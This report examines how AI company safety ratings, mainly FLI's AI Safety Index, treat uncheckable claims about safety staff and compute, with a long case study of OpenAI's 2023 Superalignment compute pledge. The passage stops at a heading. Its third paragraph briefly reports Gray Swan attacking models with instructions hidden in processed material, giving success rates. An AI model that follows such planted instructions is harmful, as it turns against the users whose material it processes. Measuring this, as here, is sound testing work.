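# How AI company ratings treat safety staffing and compute claims that outsiders cannot check

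## What a safety resourcing claim is and why outsiders cannot check it

Several organisations publish scores or grades for how safely AI companies develop and release their systems. This report calls any organisation or person that does so a rater. Raters look at many practices, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. They also look at resourcing, which is how many people and how much money and compute a company gives to safety. Compute is computing power, which engineers usually count in chips, chip-hours or operations. A safety resourcing claim is a company's statement about the staff, money or compute it gives, or will give, to safety work. Most of what raters know about resourcing comes from these claims.

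A rating starts from a list of indicators, which are items that each receive a score or feed into a grade. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), has 37 of them. FLI's staff gather evidence on each company, and seven outside experts read it and give letter grades. Anthropic came first among nine companies in the July 2026 edition, with a C+. FLI is also a campaigner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that FLI has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the documents in which companies set out how they will manage such risks, and Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report one round of that work. AI Lab Watch is a scorecard website by Zach Stein-Perlman.

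Outsiders can test for themselves some of what raters grade. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes how the start-up Gray Swan attacked models with instructions hidden in the material they were processing. The attacks succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against one Nvidia model and 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Outsiders cannot test resourcing claims this way, because a model's behaviour does not reveal how many chip-hours its makers used to study its dangers. The evidence is in payrolls, budgets and data-centre logs, all held by the company.

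Companies are not becoming more open about compute either. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score how much AI companies disclose, fell from an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers changed some indicators between the two editions, so the averages are not fully comparable, but they list compute among the subjects on which companies now disclose less. Outside estimates fill only a little of the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. That estimate is imprecise and doesn't show how OpenAI divides its chips internally.

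Most safety resourcing claims are therefore uncheckable, meaning that a rater cannot determine from the records available to it whether they are true. An uncheckable claim may well be true.

### Promises, reports and named teams

Companies make safety resourcing claims in at least three forms, and each form calls for its own check.

A company can promise future resources, as OpenAI did in July 2023 when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI did not keep the pledge. No record can confirm a promise on the day a company makes it, because the resources have not yet been used. A rater has to wait and compare later use with the promised amount, and in the meantime the company may change its plans, deliver late, or give the resources to somebody else. Long promises are especially hard to grade.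 A company that has delivered nothing after one year of a four-year promise has not yet broken it, because it could still catch up. But a rater that publishes twice a year, as FLI does, must grade the company several times before the promise falls due.

A company can also report what it is spending now or has just spent, as Anthropic did in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week from 13 to 20 July, and about 12 percent of the compute used for R&D driven by AI systems. The records behind such a report already exist, so checking the report means reading them and redoing the sum. The number can be false, or it can be correct but misleading because the company picked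 a flattering week or total. Reports also go out of date, so a rater cannot infer from a true figure for July what the company did in November.

A company can also name a team without giving its size. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their technical safety teams, OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight subteams and projects, Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability and other subjects, and Meta named its teams and linked to a report. None of the three said how many people work on these teams. This kind of claim is the easiest to check, since a rater can look for the team's papers, web page and job advertisements. It is also the least informative, because it would be true whether the team had three people or three hundred. A false claim is therefore less of a danger than a reader taking a true one as evidence of scale.

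A rater who mixes up these forms will run the wrong check. For example, finding a safety team's web page confirms that the team exists, but not that it received the compute the company promised.

### What a company must fix before anyone can test its figure

A claim about the share of compute given to safety sounds exact because it is a percentage, even when it can't be tested. To make it testable, the company has to specify what counts as safety work, the total the percentage is taken from, the period it covers, who receives the compute, and which record would show it.

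Deciding what counts as safety work is the hardest of these. Anthropic's 6 percent includes alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish regular breakdowns of their compute so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. Their definition of safety work is much stricter, because they class anything that makes AI more capable at all as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. A project that makes a model both more obedient and more useful could therefore count as safety work under Anthropic's definition but capabilities work under theirs. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is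 hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported a figure that a hurried reader could mistake for fulfillment of the 2023 pledge. The figure measures the extra compute that monitoring adds to other work, while the pledge concerned research into controlling future systems.

Then there is the total. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company as dividing its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A share of all three together will be smaller than a share of research alone, often by a lot. Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, whose numbers are only illustrative, shows how far the choice matters. Their imaginary company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities R&D, 4 percent on other R&D, 4 percent on classifiers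 that watch for misuse, and 21 percent on serving customers, including a small part that feeds back into training. The remaining 7 percent is idle. If we treat the "other R&D" as safety research, simple division gives four different answers for the same company in the same period:

| What the company counts as safety | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
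| Safety research | R&D compute | 5.9% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | R&D compute and classifiers | 11.1% |

The largest figure is nearly three times the smallest, and the company could truthfully publish any of them. When a rater compares one company's 11 percent with another's 4 percent, the entire difference may come from the definitions the companies used.

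The period a compute figure covers matters because compute use varies over time. A large training run can raise the total for some weeks and reduce safety's share, even if the safety researchers' work doesn't change. Anthropic published a figure for a single, exactly dated week, which is weak evidence about the year. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, which would make it much harder for a company to pick a favorable period.

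A company may say it gives compute to a named team or to a subject such as "alignment". Members of a named team know whether the compute arrived. When the recipient is a subject, the company can count work from anywhere in the company towards the figure, including work already under way under another name.

The last element is the record, which Dean and Larsen describe in some detail. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, and for R&D jobs the entry gives the owner, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the time window, and the code and datasets. Somebody then sorts the jobs into categories and adds up the hours. Because chips differ greatly in power, the company must first convert the hours into a common unit, and Dean and Larsen want it to publish the conversion ratios. Without conversion, a company could give its safety researchers its oldest chips and still report that they received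 a large share of chip-hours.

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, announces, "From January to June, our alignment team used 5 percent of all chip-hours, including idle time, on machines we own or rent for experiments on detecting deception in models. Our job log records these hours, converted to a standard chip." This claim specifies all five things. If Larkspur instead announced, "We devote substantial computing power to safety," it would specify none of them, and no log could prove the claim wrong.

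Headcounts need similar treatment. The company has to say which jobs count as safety jobs, whether the number is a share of all staff or of technical staff, when it counted, which teams and contractors it included, and whether a payroll or staff list backs the number. It also has to say how it counts people who divide their time. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent, or FTE, in which two half-time posts make one. The Future of Life Institute asked companies for approximate technical FTEs, told them to count each person once, under their primary team, and asked them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. These instructions are sensible, but the counting rules conflict slightly, because an engineer who spends 40 percent of her time on safety is 0.4 of an FTE but is not counted at all if her primary team is elsewhere.

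Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did give a number, "10+", for a "Safety Center". It described the center's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's restrictions. The figure has no upper limit, and it covers a kind of work that FLI had asked companies to keep separate from research.

Even a perfect figure for compute or staff would measure only an input. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls its compute figures conservative and compute an imperfect measure of safety investment, since some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. This caution is fair, and it gives raters a reason to want both compute and staffing figures.

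### Vague claims and confidential claims

Raters cannot check either of Larkspur's announcements, but for different reasons. They cannot check the 5 percent figure because the job log is private. An auditor with the log could add up the hours and say whether the figure is right. Even with full access, she could not check the other announcement, because she would have to decide for herself what "substantial" means and what safety includes, and she would then be testing her own claim instead of Larkspur's. Only the company can make a vague claim checkable, by restating it in exact terms.

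Raters should distinguish secrecy from vagueness, because companies often have decent reasons to keep information private but rarely have a good reason to make vague claims. Competitors can learn something about a company's plans from a breakdown of its compute. But a company can state exactly what it is counting, what total it is measuring against, and which dates it covers without showing anyone its logs.

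In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR examined confidential evidence on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The same arrangement would work for claims about safety compute. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public got METR's conclusions without it. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so access to evidence does not settle a loosely defined question. An exact share of chip-hours should be easier to settle than a judgement about acceleration.

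More such access may follow. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measurements like its compute figures. OpenAI has also announced embedded evaluators, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent assessments of their safety practices. Dean and Larsen worry that a company could still fool an auditor by running work on outside machines or labeling capabilities jobs as safety work. They argue that, without further safeguards, their basic method would not hold up against a company determined to cheat.

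### Three rules for scoring a claim

Raters usually cannot wait for an auditor before publishing a grade, so they need a rule for claims they cannot check. These rules differ in how much corroboration they require. Corroboration is evidence for a claim that the company did not produce or could not easily have shaped, such as an auditor's own count from the raw job log. News reports that repeat a company's figure do not corroborate it, however many there are. Mint, Business Today and Infobae all reported Anthropic's 6 percent, but all three were passing on Anthropic's own figure.

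Under the full credit rule, a rater scores a company's statement as if it were true. For example, a company gets ten points for making a safety resourcing claim that would be worth ten points if true.

Under discounted credit, a claim earns part of the score, depending on how likely the rater thinks it is to be true. In the simplest version, a rater who thinks a ten-point claim is 60 percent likely to be true awards six points.

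Under the rule "credit only with corroboration", a statement receives no credit until evidence from outside the company's control supports it. The ten-point claim therefore scores zero until someone like Larkspur's auditor confirms the figure.

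## OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge and what was later reported

OpenAI's compute pledge is a good test case for the three rules because reporters and senators tried to find out whether the company had kept it. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, about ten and a half months later. Whether the company had broken its pledge by then depends heavily on how one reads the announcement.

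### What OpenAI promised

The announcement contains two versions of the promise. In the summary at the top, OpenAI said that it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body, it added a time frame, "over the next four years", and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", where superintelligence means AI vastly smarter than humans. Someone who read only the summary could easily conclude that the new team would get the compute. But in the body OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said that it expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up.

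OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. That sentence doesn't mention compute, but it suggests new resources for a new problem. A reader in July 2023 would have been unlikely to guess that making ChatGPT's answers safer might count toward the 20 percent.

Leike clarified parts of the pledge in two podcast interviews that summer. He told Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that "secured" covered everything OpenAI had access to at the time and everything it had put in purchase orders for. He gave the same definition to Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The pledge was therefore for 20 percent of a fixed total, which included chips that had not yet arrived. Chips that OpenAI ordered in August 2023 or later would not increase the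 amount it had pledged.

Wiblin passed on a skeptical listener's question about whether the 20 percent would end up small next to OpenAI's total compute, which grows every year. Leike answered that the right comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, and that by this measure the increase was a lot more than threefold. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it acquired more chips, Leike said it depended on how things went, and that the work might turn out to need much less.

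Leike also told Wiblin that the compute was for the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". Wiblin had suggested that such a small team must have an extremely high amount of compute per person, which Leike said was the wrong way to think about it. Another team that was good at scaling might take over a method and use much of the compute. Leike said this in the summer of 2023, before anyone had accused OpenAI of breaking the pledge, so it is good evidence that the company did not mean the pledge for one team alone.

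The schedule was much less clear, partly because "compute" can mean machines or the work that machines do. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 chips for four years, researchers have a fifth of its machines throughout that period. If it instead promises a quantity of chip-hours, it can provide them on any schedule and has kept its promise once the researchers have used them. Wiblin treated the 20 percent as a quantity when he asked what would happen if the project were to "use up" its allocation, while Filan treated it as a share when he asked about keeping a proportion. Leike answered both questions as they were asked.

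When Filan asked why OpenAI had picked 20 percent and not 5 or 80, Leike said the company wanted a figure large enough to show it was serious, but not so large that people would doubt it could still train leading models. He added that nobody really knew how much compute the work would need. The team then had about 20 people, and he thought it might have 30 by the end of the year. OpenAI seems to have chosen the figure at least partly as a signal, which may be one reason it came without a budget.

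OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had bought or ordered by one day in July 2023, but people soon described the pledge as larger. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported that Leike himself had posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", as if future purchases would count. Wiblin told his listeners that OpenAI was giving over 20 percent of its computational resources. A fifth of everything OpenAI has is a far larger promise than the original, and the gap widens with every new data centre. Many who later asked whether OpenAI had kept its pledge had the larger promise in mind.

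### What the team received

Leike resigned in May 2024, a couple of days after Sutskever announced his own departure. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts on X. He wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months, and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

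Leike had run the team and made this statement under his own name, but it is weak evidence about the pledge. In the passage on compute, he gives no amount and doesn't mention the 20 percent, and even a well-funded team can struggle for compute if its plans are ambitious.

Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, supplied much of the missing detail. He cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or for equity that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk. They said OpenAI reassesses its compute allocation at quarterly meetings, between which researchers can request "flex" compute, or extra time on its chips for new projects. According to them, the Superalignment team got far less than 20 percent in the regular budget, and the leadership routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew,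 the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

Neither of them replied to Kahn, and OpenAI didn't either. Quartz asked the company too and got no immediate response.

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They measured this against the right base, which most retellings of the pledge do not. But "nothing close to 20 percent" is imprecise, since it would be true whether the team got 1 percent or 8 percent.

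One source told Kahn that there had never been clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. According to the source, nobody had told the team whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. This is surprising because Leike and Sutskever, who ran the team, had signed the announcement of the pledge.

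The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired chief executive Sam Altman and the staff forced his return. After that, they said, the team no longer had anyone with enough standing to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the team had had problems from the start. None of them disputed that there was a shortage, but when it began matters for judging the promise. A shortage that began in November could be the result of a power struggle that nobody foresaw in July, but if it existed from the start, OpenAI probably never budgeted for what it had announced.

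The team's repeated requests, which were refused, also show that it had a use for more compute. Without them, the low figure could have meant that the researchers needed no more, since Leike had said in 2023 that the work might need much less than 20 percent. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

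Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in reply to his posts and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". As Kahn read their plans, OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future, more powerful ones safe. The company had pledged the compute to make those future models safe. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the team that it was reassigning them within the company.

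### How OpenAI restated the pledge

Two months later, in a letter dated July 22 (US Senate, 2024), Brian Schatz and four other US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked him to describe the steps if it did, or give the actual percentage if it did not.

The senators cited both OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article, but their question left out that the pledge was for 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which covers far more work. The senators asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving a number.

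On July 31, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed the pledge in a letter to US lawmakers. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon's own wording was a little more careful. He referred to computing resources that OpenAI "had secured", which kept the base for the 20 percent fixed, and said the company had always intended the commitment for safety efforts across the company, not just for a specific team. The next day Altman posted a shorter version, which NDTV (2024) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI, as it had said "last july", would give at least a fifth of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company".

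OpenAI's account of its pledge was partly right. The announcement mentioned many teams, and Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was not necessarily for his team. The claim that OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to the Superalignment team goes further than the announcement did.

But in July 2023 OpenAI said the compute was for superintelligence alignment, which it described as separate from its other safety work. Altman's wording extends the pledge to safety efforts across the entire company, and the difference is large in practice. Leike told Filan in an interview that OpenAI's old alignment team had once had a practical half, which worked on aligning the company's most capable current models. After ChatGPT's success, that work spread to many other teams and became a project of probably more than a hundred people. The compute for this work would not count toward the 20 percent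 under the July 2023 wording, but it presumably would under Altman's. OpenAI could then meet its pledge without devoting any more compute to superintelligence alignment.

Altman's version is also vaguer about what the 20 percent is a share of. He wrote of "the computing resources" and did not say which. His August 2024 promise is broader in purpose than the original. It is also much larger if he meant everything OpenAI has at any given time, but not if he meant the compute of July 2023, as Kwon did. Neither man's restatement included how much compute had gone to safety so far, which the senators had wanted to know.

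### The New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Four people who had worked on or closely with the Superalignment team told the magazine that the team's actual resources were between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces the passage on the pledge, and Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the article on a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*.

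According to the same passage, the researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the article as thezvi quotes it, the denial directly follows the hardware claim and does not dispute the 1 to 2 percent figure. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also told the reporters, on the record, that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

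If Murati's remark is accurate, it is more damaging than the percentage. A company could provide a low share in the first year and still honestly plan to deliver later, but it is hard to see how it could have such a plan if one of its top executives considers the commitment unrealistic. Raters should also keep in mind, as Leike's comment suggests, that a promise of resources can help a company as soon as the company announces it, by keeping researchers from leaving, even if the resources never arrive.

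The four people may include some of Kahn's half a dozen, so a rater can't count the two groups as ten separate witnesses. The later figure is consistent with "nothing close to 20 percent" and is more precise. After each rule has produced a score, a rater still has to decide how far anonymous reports like these should change it.

Tech Brew repeated the figure less precisely, writing that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power and that the team "only got around 1%–2%". This wording encourages readers to compare the two percentages directly, although they have different bases. The 20 percent is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while the 1%–2% is a share of "the company's compute" at some later time.

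In May 2026, Sutskever testified in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that he said the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term". His remark shows how highly he valued the work, but it can't be used to calculate the team's share of compute.

### The arithmetic of the pledge

An example shows how much the size of the pledge depends on how it is read. The units and growth rate below are invented for illustration. Let 100 units be the work that all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 can do in one year, once every chip on order has arrived. If OpenAI promised a quantity of work, it promised 20 units over 48 months.

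At an even pace, this comes to 5 units a year, or "5% a year for four years". By mid-May 2024, ten and a half months into the pledge, OpenAI should have delivered 20 × 10.5 ÷ 48, or about 4.4 units.

If the company instead promised continuous use of a fifth of the machines, it had to deliver 20 units a year, or 80 over four years. By mid-May 2024 it should have delivered 17.5 units (20 × 10.5 ÷ 12). A back-loaded plan to deliver 20 units in total might provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth. Under that plan, about 0.9 units were due when OpenAI disbanded the team.

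The last column of the table is based on the assumption that OpenAI's total compute triples every year, from 100 units in the first year to 300, 900 and finally 2,700.

| Reading of the 20 percent | Due by mid-May 2024 | Due by July 2027 | Share of all compute in year four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing fifth ("20% each year") | 17.5 units | 80 units | 0.7% |
| Even pace ("5% a year") | 4.4 units | 20 units | 0.2% |
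| Back-loaded (1 unit a year, then 17) | 0.9 units | 20 units | 0.6% |

The amount due by May 2024 is twenty times larger on the most generous reading than on the least generous. The last column shows that, with this growth, OpenAI could keep even the most generous version of its promise while using less than 1 percent of its compute for superintelligence alignment in the final year. Someone who found such a figure in 2027 and compared it with 20 percent would wrongly conclude that the company had broken its promise.

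Under the popular version of the pledge, a fifth of everything OpenAI has, the total would be 800 of the company's 4,000 units over the four years. That is forty times the 20 units under the even-paced and back-loaded readings, so Leike's skeptical listener was right to worry about growth.

The New Yorker's figure has the same problem, because nobody can convert 1 to 2 percent into units without knowing the total. "The company's compute" might mean all of OpenAI's chips or only those it uses for research. It might also mean the chips running in late 2023 or the larger number running in the spring of 2024. If the total was 100 units a year, OpenAI had 87.5 units to divide over ten and a half months, and the team's 1 to 2 percent would be about 0.9 to 1.75 units. If OpenAI had delivered the pledged compute at an even pace, the team would have had 4.4 units by then.

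For a 2 percent share to amount to 4.4 units, OpenAI's running compute would have had to average two and a half times everything it had secured by July 2023, or five times for a 1 percent share. Growth that fast looks unlikely in the first ten months, since the July base already included chips on order. Some of those chips may not have been running yet, in which case the team's share amounted to less compute. The old hardware could lower the figure further if the four people meant a share of chips rather than of computing power. So the team was probably well behind an even pace, but this is an inference, and it would be wrong to say that the team got a tenth or a twentieth of what OpenAI had promised.

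The New Yorker describes the promised compute as potentially worth more than $1 billion. At exactly $1 billion for the 20 units, each is worth $50 million. At an even pace, OpenAI would have provided about $220 million worth of compute by mid-May 2024. By the same measure, 0.9 to 1.75 units would be worth roughly $45 million to $90 million.

### Which readings the reports contradict

The reports contradict the idea that the team had a standing allocation of a fifth of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. All of Kahn's sources denied it, and the New Yorker's four sources put the share far lower.

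By itself, Kahn's finding is consistent with an even pace, since a team that gets 5 percent a year, on schedule, also never gets "anything close to 20 percent". Concluding that the team had fallen behind also requires the New Yorker's figure and the assumption that OpenAI's total compute had not yet grown enormously.

A back-loaded plan fits the reported amounts best. Kahn's source gave "1% or 2%" as an example of what the early years of such a plan might look like, and the New Yorker later reported the same range. If the two percentages have roughly the same base, the team was getting what a back-loaded plan would have given it.

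Back-loading would have been reasonable. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research itself, and then run it on a very large scale. Leike told Filan that he would want this system mostly done after three years, and he told Wiblin that none of the current methods was really ready to run at scale. OpenAI would therefore have had less to spend the compute on in the first three years, and it might well have kept most of the 20 units for the fourth.

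There is little sign, though, that anyone at OpenAI had planned to back-load the compute. Nobody told the team about such a plan, according to Kahn's source, and the leadership turned down requests that were small enough to fit between two quarterly budgets. Murati also reportedly said that the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests there was no such plan. A back-loaded plan remains possible, but it looks more like an excuse that the pledge's wording allows than a decision OpenAI made in 2023.

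If the pledge was a promise to the team, OpenAI had broken it by May 2024, whatever the schedule. It disbanded the team that month, before the team had received its 20 units.

The body of the announcement and Leike's interviews suggest that OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, not to a particular team. If so, it is much harder to tell from the reports whether OpenAI kept the pledge. Kahn and the New Yorker describe what one team received, but other teams may have spent compute on the same problem, and some of the reassigned researchers may have continued their work elsewhere in the company. The treatment of the Superalignment team is still strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities, because the company was refusing chips to the team it had called its chief bet. It would be odd, though possible, for a company to deny compute to its main effort on a problem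 while giving plenty to side efforts on the same problem. Neither investigation gives a total for the compute the whole company spent on alignment.

Altman's August 2024 restatement of the pledge is even harder to disprove. It covers safety efforts across the entire company, which could include training ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests, screening users for abuse and testing new models before release. These activities may already use a lot of compute, but OpenAI has not said which of them count, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company passed 20 percent long ago or is still far below it.

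The reporting establishes, as far as anonymous sources can, that OpenAI gave its flagship safety team a small share of its compute and refused the team's requests for more. Leike's posts broadly support this. The stronger claim that OpenAI never delivered the 20 percent is well supported only if OpenAI promised the compute to that team.

The four years formally end in July 2027. At an even pace, OpenAI would have had to provide about 16 of the 20 units for superintelligence alignment by early October 2026. An auditor checking whether it has done so would need the July 2023 purchase orders, the job logs since then and OpenAI's decision on which jobs count.

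## Full credit: taking the company's statement as true

Raters have no auditor inside OpenAI, so the simplest thing they can do is believe the company. Under full credit, a rater confirms that the company made the statement and awards the points if it matches the wording of the indicator, without checking whether the statement is true.

Larkspur, the invented company, announced that its alignment team used 5 percent of all chip-hours from January to June. Suppose one indicator awards 10 points to any company that publishes the share of compute it uses for safety research, and another awards 10 points if that share is at least 5 percent. Under full credit, Larkspur gets all 20 points. Anyone can confirm the first 10 by looking up the published share, but the second 10 depend on a job log that nobody outside Larkspur has seen.

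Full credit therefore suits some ratings better than others. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose, so publishing a figure matters most. A false figure would still earn the same point as a true one, unless the researchers could detect it. Full credit is a bigger problem for ratings of safety practices, because they are meant to measure what a company does, and the published figure is only the company's own claim.

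### FLI's assumption that companies tell the truth

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states this rule openly. In the limitations section of its Summer 2026 index, it says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It calls this a significant limitation, given the high stakes. FLI has published four editions since November 2024, and its home page still listed the summer edition as current in autumn 2026, so no later edition has changed the assumption.

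FLI relies on companies' own words for much of its evidence. Its staff collect system cards, research papers, policies and interviews, and they prefer documents that come directly from a company, although they also use journalism. In April 2026 they emailed the companies a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. FLI copied the answers into its experts' grading sheets and labeled them as survey answers. The experts can therefore see that a claim comes from the company, but they get nothing to test it with. Completing the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can earn some credit just for answering.

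The survey asked which safeguards each company requires when its staff use its most advanced models internally. Z.ai ticked four boxes, including analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity and live monitoring of suspicious outputs. In the grading sheet, FLI wrote that it had found no public plan for such monitoring at Z.ai, then listed the four safeguards, citing the survey. The published report counts "internal-deployment threat mitigation" among Z.ai's progress highlights, and the grading sheet cites no evidence for that indicator except Z.ai's own statements.

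The boxes did not help Z.ai much, though. It got an F in existential safety, the domain that covers internal monitoring. This may be partly because FLI's definition of the indicator rules out general statements that lack technical details, thresholds or timelines. So a grader can believe everything a company says and still find that it gave too little detail. Requiring details also makes lying harder, because more employees will know that a detailed claim is false.

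The Future of Life Institute (FLI) assumes that companies' official reports are true, but it does not treat their commitments as reliable evidence of what they do. On the index's web page, FLI writes that the public messaging of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverges from how their companies behave, and that this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". These positions are consistent because official reports are about the present or the past, while commitments are about the future. A company can report its current safeguards honestly and still break its promises. FLI makes a similar distinction in its risk assessment domain, where it says it considers assessments that companies have carried out, not stated commitments.

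None of the 37 indicators counts safety staff or safety compute. FLI says it designed its indicators around what companies disclose. For example, companies rarely publish how much they invest in protecting their models from theft, so FLI looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their systems. This avoids a lot of bad guesses, but it also means companies help decide what raters grade them on. A company that would look bad on some measure has a reason to keep the numbers private, and if its competitors do the same, the measure may never become an indicator.

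### What the staffing question produced

FLI still asks about staffing in its survey, in a question about technical FTEs, meaning researchers and research engineers. The table shows the answers FLI printed beside its count of each company's publications on extreme risks. FLI took that count from AI Lab Watch's collection and extended it to May 2026.

| Company | Answer to the staffing question | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 |
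|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four named teams "and more", no headcount | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | None printed | 40 |
| OpenAI | Two leaders, eight subteams and projects, no headcount | 28 |
| Meta | Named teams and a link to a report, no headcount | 9 |
| Z.ai | One "Safety Center", "10+" | 0 |

Google DeepMind returned the survey, but the tables show no answer from it to the staffing question. It may have skipped the question, or FLI may have lost the answer in layout. The tables contain at least one error, in the row just above, where a comment about Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A grader should therefore not treat the missing answer as a refusal.

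A grader can use a list of team names to confirm that the teams exist, see which subjects the company claims to work on, and check whether it has published anything on them. If she keeps the list until the next edition, she can ask what happened to any team that has disappeared, which would have been useful to ask OpenAI in the summer of 2024.

She cannot tell from the lists which company has more safety researchers. OpenAI's list is longer than Anthropic's, but OpenAI may just have divided its work more finely. OpenAI also listed "subteams and projects" together, and a project might occupy one person for a few months.

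Publications are much easier to verify than headcounts, but they are a poor substitute. FLI counted 2 safety publications by OpenAI in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. A grader who used these counts to judge resources would have seen a sharp improvement in 2024, the year OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Papers often appear months after the work behind them, so some of the 12 may have come from research that OpenAI was no longer supporting by the end of that year. Z.ai's count of zero is also misleading, because its Safety Center works on the safety of current products, which FLI mostly leaves out of its count.

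Companies that say nothing do worst. xAI did not return the survey, and FLI found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and recommended that it build a substantial one. That judgement may well be fair, but FLI admits that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, and full credit makes this problem worse. xAI could have written "10+" in the survey without hiring anyone, and it would then have had at least as much evidence of a team as Z.ai did.

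### How SaferAI grades documents

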